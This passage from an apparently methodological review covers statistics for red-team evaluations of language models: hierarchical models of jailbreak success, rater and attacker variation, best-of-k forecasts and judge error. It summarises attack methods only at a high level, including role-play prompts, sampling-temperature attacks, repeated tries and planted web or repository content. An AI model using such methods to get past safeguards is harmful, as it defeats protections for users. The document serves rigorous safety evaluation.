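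The model for attack success is a Bayesian logistic regression with varying effects for prompts and raters. The priors for their standard deviations are exponential with a mean of 1, which allows large differences. The estimated standard deviation among prompts was 1.74 on the logit scale. If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, prompts one standard deviation above and below it succeed about 39% and 2% of the time. A different set of prompts could therefore produce a very different overall success rate for the same target models.

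Including the prompt effect widens the intervals. The odds of success were 3.1 times as high for role-play attacks as for attacks that add noise or distractions, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.0. The interval is wide because each scenario used only one technique, and only 33 scenarios used noise. Treating all the ratings as independent would have made the interval several times narrower and seriously overstated the precision of the estimate.

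It doesn't prevent a similar mistake in comparisons between target models or languages. Nine people rated each response, but the statistical model has no varying effect for the response. If a target model happens to give one unusually harmful response, all nine ratings will probably be high, and the analysis treats them as nine independent pieces of evidence about that target model. In the worst case, when raters agree perfectly, the standard errors for these comparisons are too small by a factor of three.

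Most of the large differences would remain after this correction. Observed success rates ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41% for Pixtral Large. But one of the paper's central findings, that attacks with harmful images become more effective in Spanish, might not hold. The estimated odds ratio is 1.58, with an interval from 1.33 to 1.87. If the standard error is too small by a factor of three, the interval widens to about 0.95 to 2.6 and no longer excludes 1. If the correlation among ratings of the same response is 0.5, the factor is 2.2 and the interval is about 1.1 to 2.3. The real correlation is probably between these two cases or lower, but a model with a response effect would have estimated it.

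Ford and colleagues also argue that their model reveals structure that simple totals would miss, but their best-known example is visible in the totals. Pixtral Large had a higher success rate than Qwen Omni in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but a lower one in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%). The hierarchical model helps researchers judge whether that reversal could be due to chance.

### Other attack data from 2026

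Feffer and colleagues conclude from their automated attacks that the area of risk named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. They base this on estimated standard deviations, on the logit scale, of 0.214 across three areas of risk and 0.273 across five target models. With so few groups, even if the researchers knew each group's effect exactly, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 1.3 for areas of risk and from 0.16 to 0.78 for target models. The 20,812 attacks can't narrow these ranges, so the data hardly support ranking the two influences.

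Other studies of attacks use no varying effects. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) analyses 1,917 runs of coding agents in software repositories that contain planted attacks. It uses a flat logistic regression to test whether the wording of the user's request changes the attack success rate. Terse requests had 0.71 times the odds of a successful attack (interval 0.51 to 0.98).

A flat model is not always overconfident in a case like this. If every repository received every wording, differences among repositories largely cancel. The result then holds for these repositories but may not hold for others, where terse wording could have a different effect. The evidence is weak either way, because the study compared three wordings with the baseline and the p-value of 0.036 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017.

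### HiBayES on coding and reasoning tests

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES offers red teams software and a step-by-step procedure. The analyst specifies a model, checks what its priors imply, samples from the posterior, checks the sampling and summarises the results. Finally, if the question requires it, the analyst compares several models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each model would predict new data, with a penalty for complexity. The paper leaves out posterior predictive checks, which would show whether even the best model fits the data badly.

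Its first example compares how Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed on coding and reasoning questions. In simplified form, the model is

correct answers in domain *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

logit(*p*ⱼ) ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*)

*σ* ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

with further priors for *μ*. The estimates were 47% for coding, from 1,257 questions, and 84% for reasoning, from 6,768. With this much data the hierarchical model has little to add, and the estimates are close to the raw percentages.

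Luettgau and colleagues emphasise the overall score instead. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because the reasoning set is more than five times as large as the other. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domains. They present the pooled figure as an overestimate, but it is an average over answers, whereas the hierarchical estimate is in effect an average over domains. Averaging the two domain percentages gives about 66% without any model, and for these two domains the ordinary margin of error around that average is 1.5 points. They also argue that a conventional comparison would require padding the smaller set or discarding data from the larger. That is true of a paired *t*-test, but the two domains contain different questions, so they can be compared with a test for independent groups, which doesn't require equal sample sizes.

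The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. The hierarchical model in HiBayES gives more informative output than *t*-tests, but both methods showed that GPT-4o was better on the same two sets.

The third example is closer to a red-team study because it has few attempts per task. Four models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, usually with ten attempts per task in each configuration. Most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%, and a beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial model. This result is relevant to attacks because some prompts work almost every time and others almost never. However, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, found two peaks that a single Beta distribution could not fit.

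Luettgau and colleagues also use the GAIA comparison as evidence that more reasoning effort improves performance. But their best model differs from the null model both in including reasoning effort and in using the Beta distribution, so its better WAIC score could come from either change or both. The estimated effects of reasoning effort for o1 and o3-mini are more direct evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute says the HiBayES framework gives robust estimates even with little data. The three examples don't test this, because the smallest set of questions has 257 items and the GAIA data contain 11,650 observations. The examples also don't compare the estimates with a known answer.

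### A tight prior and a small study

In the first HiBayES example, the large samples keep the domain estimates near 47% and 84% despite the tight HalfNormal(0.1) prior, but the prior still pulls *σ* toward zero. The two domains differ by about 1.8 on the logit scale, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3, yet the most probable value of *σ* is only about 0.35. The prediction interval for a third domain would therefore be too narrow.

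The six-family study has no large samples to limit the prior's effect. With the same prior for *σ*, which has a scale of 0.1, the estimate for Family F is about 25%, compared with an observed rate of 65%, and the estimates for the other five families are close to 20%. This tight prior would make the most dangerous technique in the study look unremarkable. With a scale of 1, the estimate for Family F is about 57%.

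Real attack data suggest that such a tight prior is a poor default for prompts. Ford and colleagues estimated a standard deviation more than 17 times this prior's scale. Feffer and colleagues found a much smaller spread among target models, so the right scale depends on the grouping. HiBayES uses 0.5 instead of 0.1 for tasks and models in the GAIA example, but red-teamers who copy the code from the first two examples would get the tight prior. The prior predictive check that the paper recommends is their best chance of noticing the problem.

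### Showing that two models are equally vulnerable

A red team that has changed a safety filter might want to show that the new version is no easier to attack. Under the HiBayES rule, two versions are equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. Collecting less data on one version widens its interval, which perversely makes a finding of equivalence more likely.

Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 400 attempts and the new one in 2 of 10. With flat priors and independent attempts, the interval is 7% to 13% for the old version and 6% to 52% for the new one. The first interval lies inside the second, so the versions count as equivalent under the rule. But the posterior probability that the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other is only about 21%.

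A sound analysis starts by choosing the largest difference that would not matter, then calculates the posterior probability that the true difference is smaller. The frequentist counterpart uses two one-sided tests, which must reject both a large increase and a large decrease.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) applies the second approach to attack data. The attackers plant content on topics that have little other material on the web, and an attack succeeds if an LLM cites, uses or lists that content. The study fits a Bayesian logistic model with a varying effect for each topic, then tests whether the choice of LLM, the tone of the prompt and the attacker's search optimisation affect the odds of success. For all three, it rules out changes by a factor of two or more.

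That margin is wide. If the baseline success rate is 20%, halving or doubling the odds gives 11% or 33%, and many security teams would care about a difference of that size. The study therefore concludes only that large effects are unlikely. It also fits the model by variational inference, a fast approximation that often understates uncertainty. Understating uncertainty makes equivalence easier to establish, so MCMC would be safer here.

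### Differences between questions and differences between attempts

The NIST study has the broadest data of the applications, covering 22 language models and three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Keller and colleagues use both real and simulated results to compare mixed models with averages computed without regression.

On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals for generalised accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the test. Asking each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The estimates were similar. NIST reports that the mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions and on the model being well specified. Narrowness alone is therefore not evidence that an interval is better. The analysis also used 22 models to estimate how hard each question is, while a red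 team may have two or three.

On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. If the same is true of attacks, a red team should estimate the strength of its prompts from the test results instead of relying on its own judgement.

The mixed model also estimates the two parts of the variation that Miller separates: differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Both can differ between tasks with similar scores. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions.

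Tasks with the same average can therefore call for different designs. For example, two tasks might each have 100 independent questions and an accuracy of 83%. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the estimated accuracy on questions of that kind is 3.8 points for both tasks. Ten attempts per question reduce it to only 3.6 points if 90% of the variance lies between questions, but to 2.5 points if 40% does. These shares are invented, but a red team could estimate its own from a pilot with a few repeats per prompt. If most of the variation lies between prompts, as the large spread in the jailbreak data suggests it may, the team should use its remaining budget for new prompts.

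## Studies of human raters and red-teamers

Adding new prompts reduces the uncertainty that comes from prompts but not from people. Human raters often decide which responses count as harmful, and in manual red teaming, attackers also choose which attacks to try. Both groups tend to be small, and each person supplies many rows of data.

If one strict rater scores ten conversations, the strictness affects all ten scores, so averaging them doesn't remove it. If ten raters each scored one conversation, the strict and lenient ones would partly cancel out. Scores of the same conversation also resemble each other, because most people will object to a very offensive one. When every rater scores every conversation, the groupings by rater and by conversation are crossed, and a hierarchical model gives each grouping its own varying effect.

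### 252 raters and 1,340 conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted an early and unusually large hierarchical model in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. Their data contain 1,340 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The 252 raters came from India and the United States. Between 60 and 104 of them scored each conversation, for a total of 101,286 rater-conversation pairs, or about 400 per rater.

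The raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about each conversation. The overall rating was unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", unsure if at least one answer was "unsure" and none was "unsafe", and safe otherwise. The outcome is therefore ordinal. A cumulative probit model places each rating on an underlying scale of perceived harm and estimates two cut-offs that divide the scale into safe, unsure and unsafe. Rater and conversation effects move a rating up or down the scale, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1.

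The paper describes a comparison of seven models, but its results list eight. The simplest contain only rater and conversation effects. Others add race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the "intersectional" models let the effect of race or ethnicity depend on the other characteristics. Some also use experts' ratings of how harmful a conversation was, which exist for about half of the conversations. Homan and colleagues chose the models that they estimated would predict left-out ratings most accurately.

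The intersectional model scored only slightly better than the model without interactions, by 25 points on a score of about −47,000 for the full data and by 4 points on about −26,500 for the expert-rated conversations. The paper gives no standard errors for these differences. The simplest model has a much lower score, about −56,400, probably because it covers more ratings. The score is a sum over ratings, and 44 raters did not report their race, so the software would have dropped them from the larger models.

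The variation among raters is a more robust result. In the simplest model for the full data, the standard deviation is about 0.85 among raters and 0.89 among conversations, after converting the published figures back to the model's scale. Raters account for about 28% of the total variance, nearly as much as conversations (32%), and noise accounts for the other 40%. If a typical rater has a 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a rater one standard deviation stricter has about a 50% chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has about a 5% chance.

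For a simple count of "unsafe" ratings, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between two scores that one rater gives to different conversations. The design effect for ten such scores is 1 + 9 × 0.17, or 2.5, so they provide about as much information as four independent scores. Even thousands of scores from one rater would provide no more information than about six independent ones. The true spread among raters may be larger, because the researchers excluded 31 raters as unreliable, and one of the signs they used was frequent disagreement with other raters.

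### Demographic differences and small groups

Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Among white raters, the model's reference group, the oldest of three age groups was 0.61 lower on the underlying scale than the youngest (95% credible interval 0.37 to 0.85). If the youngest group rated a conversation unsafe 30% of the time, the oldest would do so about 13% of the time.

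Race and gender had no clear effects on their own in the intersectional model, but the gap between women and men varied by ethnicity. The gap was 0.77 lower among East Asian raters than among white raters (0.08 to 1.46), and East Asian women reported fewer risks than East Asian men. Among South Asian raters it was 0.45 higher than among white raters, but the interval includes zero (−0.14 to 1.04). The paper also exponentiates such coefficients and presents the results as odds ratios, for example calling one group "3.12 times more likely" to report unsafe content. Exponentiating gives odds ratios in a logistic model but not in a probit model like the paper's, so these multipliers can't be taken literally.

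For the ten Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for white raters. The paper also reports that Indigenous raters without a college education were more likely to call conversations unsafe. That estimate is 1.14 on the underlying scale, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.75, and it comes from a comparison among only ten people. It is too uncertain to support a conclusion about Indigenous people in general, but it is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

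The model pools estimates across individual raters and conversations, but not across demographic groups. Each group has its own coefficient with a wide prior, so a small group's estimate stays separate from those of other groups and has a wide interval. When the data contain no information about a coefficient, the result is just the prior. For example, the coefficient for multiracial raters in the second round of data collection is 0.00, with an interval from −3.3 to 3.4.

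Partial pooling would pull each group's estimate toward the overall average, with smaller groups moving more. Suppose the standard deviation were 0.3 among group averages and 0.81 among raters within a group, as in the intersectional model. The estimate for the ten Indigenous raters would move about 42% of the way toward the overall average, while the estimate for the 48 white raters would move only 13%. This guards against mistaking the views of a few unusual people for those of a community, but it can hide a real minority view.

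### A majority of three

Many studies have three raters score each item and use the majority answer. An example from Homan and colleagues shows how unstable that answer can be. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

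Leaving out the unsure, the share who said "safe" is 35/96, or 36.5%. A random panel of three returns a majority of "safe" if two or three of its members say so, which has a probability of

3 × 0.365² × 0.635 + 0.365³ = 0.30

The panel therefore contradicts the larger group about 30% of the time. The rate would be 36% for a single rater, 26% for a panel of five and 20% for a panel of nine, so adding raters lowers it only slowly when opinion is this divided.

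The result also depends on who is on the panel. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% rated the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. At those rates, a majority of a three-person panel would rate it unsafe 78% of the time if all three raters were Black and 30% of the time if all three were white.

### What two or three raters can reveal

If the same three people score a whole study, they also provide very little information about how much raters differ in general. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on tests scored by language models, points out that a variance among *n* systems has only *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The same applies to raters. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the true standard deviation among raters if strictness follows a normal distribution and the study has measured each rater's strictness perfectly. Real measurements are imperfect, so real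 intervals would be wider.

| Raters in the study | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

When two or three raters score the same conversations, researchers can tell how often the raters disagree and which one is strictest, but not whether that rater is stricter than most people. If each rater scores different conversations, researchers can't even tell whether a rater is strict or was given worse conversations.

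How well a study can estimate how much raters differ depends on its total number of raters, not the number per conversation. A study with three raters per conversation can do this reasonably well if it draws them from a pool of fifty, gives them overlapping sets of conversations and records who gave each score. But if each rater scores a conversation only once, the study can't distinguish a rater's lasting reaction to that conversation from a momentary lapse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* runs its model judges three times for the same reason.

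### Disagreement as error and as information

We can't tell from the spread among raters whether the strict or the lenient ones are right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, assume that every case has a true answer, such as a fact in a patient's record, and that observers sometimes get it wrong. Their method uses each observer's estimated error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every case, then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

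A model that estimates each rater's error rates can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful. Rater A flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, while raters B and C each flag 60% and 30%. If only A flags a response, the odds that it is harmful are 0.25 × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.70)², or about 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If B and C misunderstood the instructions in the same way, the model would count one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence.

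In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) consider that disagreement among raters may reflect their backgrounds. Their index divides the agreement within a demographic group by the agreement between that group and everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test a value, they repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculate the index. They keep each rater's scores together, so the test doesn't treat those scores as independent.

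They applied the index to 350 conversations, all scored by the same 104 raters, from the last round of data that Homan and colleagues used. The index was 1.26 for white men and 0.54 for Asian women, but only the result for white men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Age groups showed no significant pattern, even though age was the clearest effect in the hierarchical model. Both results can be right, because a group can be stricter on average without its members agreeing more closely with each other. The papers share raters, so neither independently confirms the other.

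A second data set, with ratings of offensive posts from 4,309 people in 21 countries, showed more group patterns, particularly by region. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't fully separate disagreement due to differences in perspective from disagreement due to poor training or other unwanted causes.

The two views imply different estimands. For Dawid and Skene, the estimand is the share of responses that are truly harmful, so the lynching conversation is either harmful or not, and dozens of raters got it wrong. If disagreement is treated as information, the estimand is the share of a specified population that would call the response harmful. For that conversation, the share is about 64% among these raters, excluding those who were unsure, and a different mix of people would give a different figure.

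Whether to treat disagreement among raters as error should depend on the harm. Untrained raters who disagree with a chemist about whether instructions would produce a working poison are probably wrong, because that is a question of fact. But whether a joke is demeaning depends partly on the people it targets, so treating minority answers as errors could remove evidence the study needs. A hierarchical model can be used in either case, but only if the analyst decides which average to report.

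### More conversations or more raters

A fixed budget can pay for many conversations with few raters or few conversations with many. If the same *K* raters score all *N* conversations, the design effect has one term for each grouping:

1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*(rater) + (*K* − 1)*ρ*(conversation)

The model from Homan and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.17 between ratings by the same rater and about 0.19 between ratings of the same conversation, with 27% of ratings unsafe. The table shows the standard error that these values give for the overall unsafe rate from 1,000 scores.

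| Conversations | Raters per conversation | Same raters throughout | New raters for every conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 18.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 8.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 25 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points | 6.2 points |

With a fixed panel, the best design has similar numbers of raters and conversations. If every score comes from a new person, one rater per conversation is best, but that requires 1,000 people. Most real studies fall between the two columns. When one panel compares two target models, differences in raters' general strictness largely cancel out, but some raters may judge one model more harshly than other raters do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding judges, not items, can reduce the variance this causes.

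The correlations will differ from study to study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot and using them to project the standard error for each possible design. In its applications, which used language models as scorers, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance, and the most common of these was the choice of judge.

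Several studies have simulated the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters per item, but for a different task, comparing two models' labels with human labels. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) made one simulated model slightly worse than the other and looked for the smallest budget that detected the difference. With data based on the chatbot conversations, they needed 1,000 scores when they measured majority-vote accuracy, which worked best with one rater per conversation. They needed only 500 scores, with 80 raters per conversation, when they used a measure that compares the full spread of opinion.

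That second design covers only about six conversations. It works in the simulation because the worse model has added noise on every item, whereas real models may differ on some prompts and not on others. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this research that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. But that conclusion depends on judging designs by their p-values. For the same measure and budget, seven raters per conversation gave the narrowest confidence interval.

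*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that adding raters helped more than adding items for measures of average error, but adding items helped more for a measure that counts which model wins on each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

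The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also do not account for one person scoring many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling whole raters. With 5,000 scores of the chatbot conversations, this raised the p-value for majority-vote accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. In a set of social media comments where the same people scored batches of 20, the number of scores needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500. None of these studies measured attack success, so a red team would learn more from a pilot with its own raters.

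### Differences among attackers

Human attackers differ in skill, in the time they spend and in how often they try, which adds further variation to the data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on AI defences, warns that people in open competitions range from beginners to experts, and that many attempts may come from beginners or from people who repeatedly submit the same attack.

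Suppose one expert succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, while nine beginners make 110 attempts each and succeed 10 times in total. The success rate is 1.6% across all attempts, 6.9% when averaged across attackers, and 60% for the expert. A developer worried about determined attackers needs the expert's rate, which is almost impossible to see from the overall percentage.

A hierarchical model can estimate each attacker's skill, but most studies have little data per person. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent up to 45 minutes each attacking a language model. They made 82 attempts, about four per person, each lasting between 1 and 26 turns. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. If attackers' true success rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, partial pooling would move each person's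 estimate about 70% of the way toward the overall success rate of 63%. Someone who succeeded in all four attempts would have an estimated success rate of 74%.

Attackers learn as they go, become tired, and may stop after a success. A model with only an attacker effect treats each person's skill as constant, so it should also include the order of the attempts or the time spent. The number of attempts may depend on skill, and weighting by attempts would then give some kinds of attacker too much influence.

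There is very little evidence on how much human attackers of AI systems differ from one another. The jailbreak model of Ford and colleagues, for example, does not include an effect for who wrote each prompt. The closest human example is from ordinary cybersecurity, where *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) fitted a mixed model with participant effects to data from professionals attacking a simulated company network. It tested whether psychological traits predict which techniques people use, not how often they succeed.

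Studies with AI attackers have better data. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), successive versions of an attacking model faced successive versions of a defending model, with 120 attempts per pairing. Average success varied by 33 percentage points across attackers and 31 across defenders. Some attackers were also unusually effective against particular defenders, and the variance of this interaction was six times what chance alone would produce. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attacking models' success correlated most strongly with their scores on social science questions.

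Feffer and colleagues used a single attacking model in their main experiment. When they repeated it with a stronger attacker, success rates rose overall, but the main effects of the instructions were similar. Two models are too few to estimate how much attacking models vary, and the simulations included no human attackers, so they don't measure how much people would differ.

*LearnLM* (2024), a Google evaluation of AI tutors, used a design that human red teams could adopt. One group of teaching experts played students in 2,360 conversations, and a second group gave 10,192 assessments of those conversations. People in both groups contributed repeatedly, so the researchers analysed the data with Bayesian hierarchical regressions. In a red-teaming version, attackers would replace the students, and the team would need to record who made each attempt and who scored it.

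## Experiments on how success is counted

Better data on attackers and raters help little if two studies count success differently. One study may count a harmful request as answered only if the first response complies, while another counts it if any of several hundred responses does. An automatic judge can also skew a comparison by misclassifying one system's responses more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues examined both problems using their own experiments and published examples.

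In their framework, each ASR estimates an underlying probability, and its threat model defines which responses count as undesirable, which population of harmful requests matters and what the attacker can do. Comparing two ASRs makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each ASR measures its own probability accurately ("measurement validity"). They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would be unacceptable however many patients took part.

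### One response against 392

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for the attack they proposed, which changes only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and 0.31 for an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

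The established attack got one response per request. The new one got eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge then decided whether it was a success. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the two attacks' success rates can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 tries as well, using the strings it generates on the way to its final one.

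They repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They collected 49 responses to each request under every setting and added settings with a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

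This happened because a higher temperature changed how success was spread across requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 tries even a small chance per try adds up. The smaller 7B model showed a clearer rise in the single-response rate too, so the settings may matter more for some models than for others.

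In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate attacks beat repeating the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but their baseline was a single response to the unaltered request, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%.

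The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The result does show that an attack given 50 tries should be compared with a baseline given 50 tries, but it doesn't show how current models would respond to repetition.

A success rate depends on how results are combined across attack templates, as well as on the number of tries. Suppose each of three templates always works on a different 30 of 100 requests. The best single template has a success rate of 30%, but for 90% of the requests, at least one template works. Published papers have used "Top-1" for both quantities.

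Choosing the best template and reporting its success rate on the same requests also biases the reported rate upward. If 20 templates all have a true success rate of 20% and a study tries each on 50 requests, the highest-scoring template will score about 31% on average. Testing the chosen template on new requests removes this bias.

### Success within k tries

The arithmetic behind these results is short. If a base prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

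1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A study usually reports the average of this quantity over many prompts, which depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose the success rates of prompts follow a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, as in the beta-binomial model. The chance that the first try fails is *b*/(*a* + *b*). After one failure, the updated distribution for that prompt is Beta(*a*, *b* + 1), so the chance that the next try also fails is (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Continuing in this way gives the average chance that all *k* tries fail:

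*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)

If every prompt has a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the rates instead follow Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has the same 1% average, the chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99/1 × 1.99/2 × … × 99.99/100, or 0.949, so only about 5% of prompts succeed within 100 tries. Under that distribution, about 93% of prompts have a success rate below one in a thousand, while 0.7% succeed more than half the time. These high-rate prompts account for most of the average, and repeating them adds little because they usually succeed early.

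| Tries | All prompts at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 7% |

For a given average success rate, the chance of success within *k* tries is always lower when the rate varies among prompts. A developer therefore can't predict what a persistent attacker would achieve from the average single-response rate alone. The developer also needs the spread among prompts, which a hierarchical model estimates but a plain percentage leaves out.

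### Forecasting more tries than the study made

If a study makes *n* tries per prompt and *k* is no larger than *n*, no model is necessary. The analyst can calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* tries, chosen from the *n*, that contain at least one success. With *c* successes this share is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C counts the ways of choosing. For a prompt with two successes in ten tries, the estimate for five tries is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the earlier formula gives 67%, because that shortcut is biased downward. It is at its worst for a prompt with no successes, which it treats as safe for ever.

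Forecasts beyond *n* tries need a distribution of success rates, such as the Beta mixture in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. The average chance that all *k* tries fail is then a weighted average of one product per mixture component, so a single fit gives an estimate for every *k*. One of the paper's measures averages success within *k* tries over every *k* from 1 to 60. With ten observed trials per task, the mixture reduced the average error on this measure from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The shortcut became more accurate than the mixture at about 40 trials, and the paper recommends the counting formula once the number of trials reaches *k*.

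The paper also provides 95% intervals, which contained the 80-trial reference value for all 20 AI models on one set of 30 mathematics problems with five trials each. This is a weak test because the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide and included uncertainty from the choice of problems, even though the reference value came from the same 30 problems.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They fitted a single Beta distribution to results on 159 harmful requests, combining three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they forecast success within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points and a largest error of about 6. The shortcut's average error was 12.0 points. With only 40 of the requests, their average error rose only to 2.9 points, which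 is encouraging for small studies.

Their preferred forecast starts from the observed share of requests that succeed within *n* tries. When rates follow a Beta distribution, the share still unbroken after *k* tries falls roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*a*). If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and *a* is 0.3, ten times as many tries multiply the unbroken 40% by 10^(−0.3), or about one half, so the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%. Their interval for this forecast includes error in *a* but not in the observed 60%. With 159 requests, that figure has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points when generalising to similar requests.

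In the same data, the ranking of two attacks changed with the number of tries, so a ranking needs to state that number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one method had a lower success rate than the other on a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

Forecasts far beyond the data depend on the prompts that are hardest to break, and a study has the least information about those prompts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived two patterns for the share of prompts still unbroken after *k* attempts. If some prompts have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, this share falls slowly, as a power of *k*. If a strong attack gives even the hardest prompt some minimum chance of being broken, the share eventually falls exponentially. Attacks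 on a small Llama model departed clearly from the slow pattern, while attacks on a stronger commercial model stayed close to it. A Beta distribution always includes prompts with success rates near zero, so it can produce only the slow pattern and would eventually underestimate a strong attack.

The opposite error occurs if some prompts never succeed. Suppose half of prompts have a success rate of zero and half have a rate of 2%. Then 43% of prompts succeed within 100 tries, and the share can never exceed 50%. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance predicts 50% for 100 tries, which is fairly close, but 91% for 1,000. A model that fits tolerably over the observed range can therefore be far off for ten times as many tries. All these forecasts also assume independent tries, which is unrealistic for human attackers, who may also lose their accounts long before the thousandth try.

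### What judge errors do to a success rate

So far the judge has made no mistakes. A real judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Let *α* be the true success rate (not, as earlier, the intercept of a logistic model). The judge marks a response as a success either correctly, with probability TPR × *α*, or wrongly, with probability FPR × (1 − *α*). The expected result is

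expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but its labels give success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures determine the error rates in the table.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
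| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
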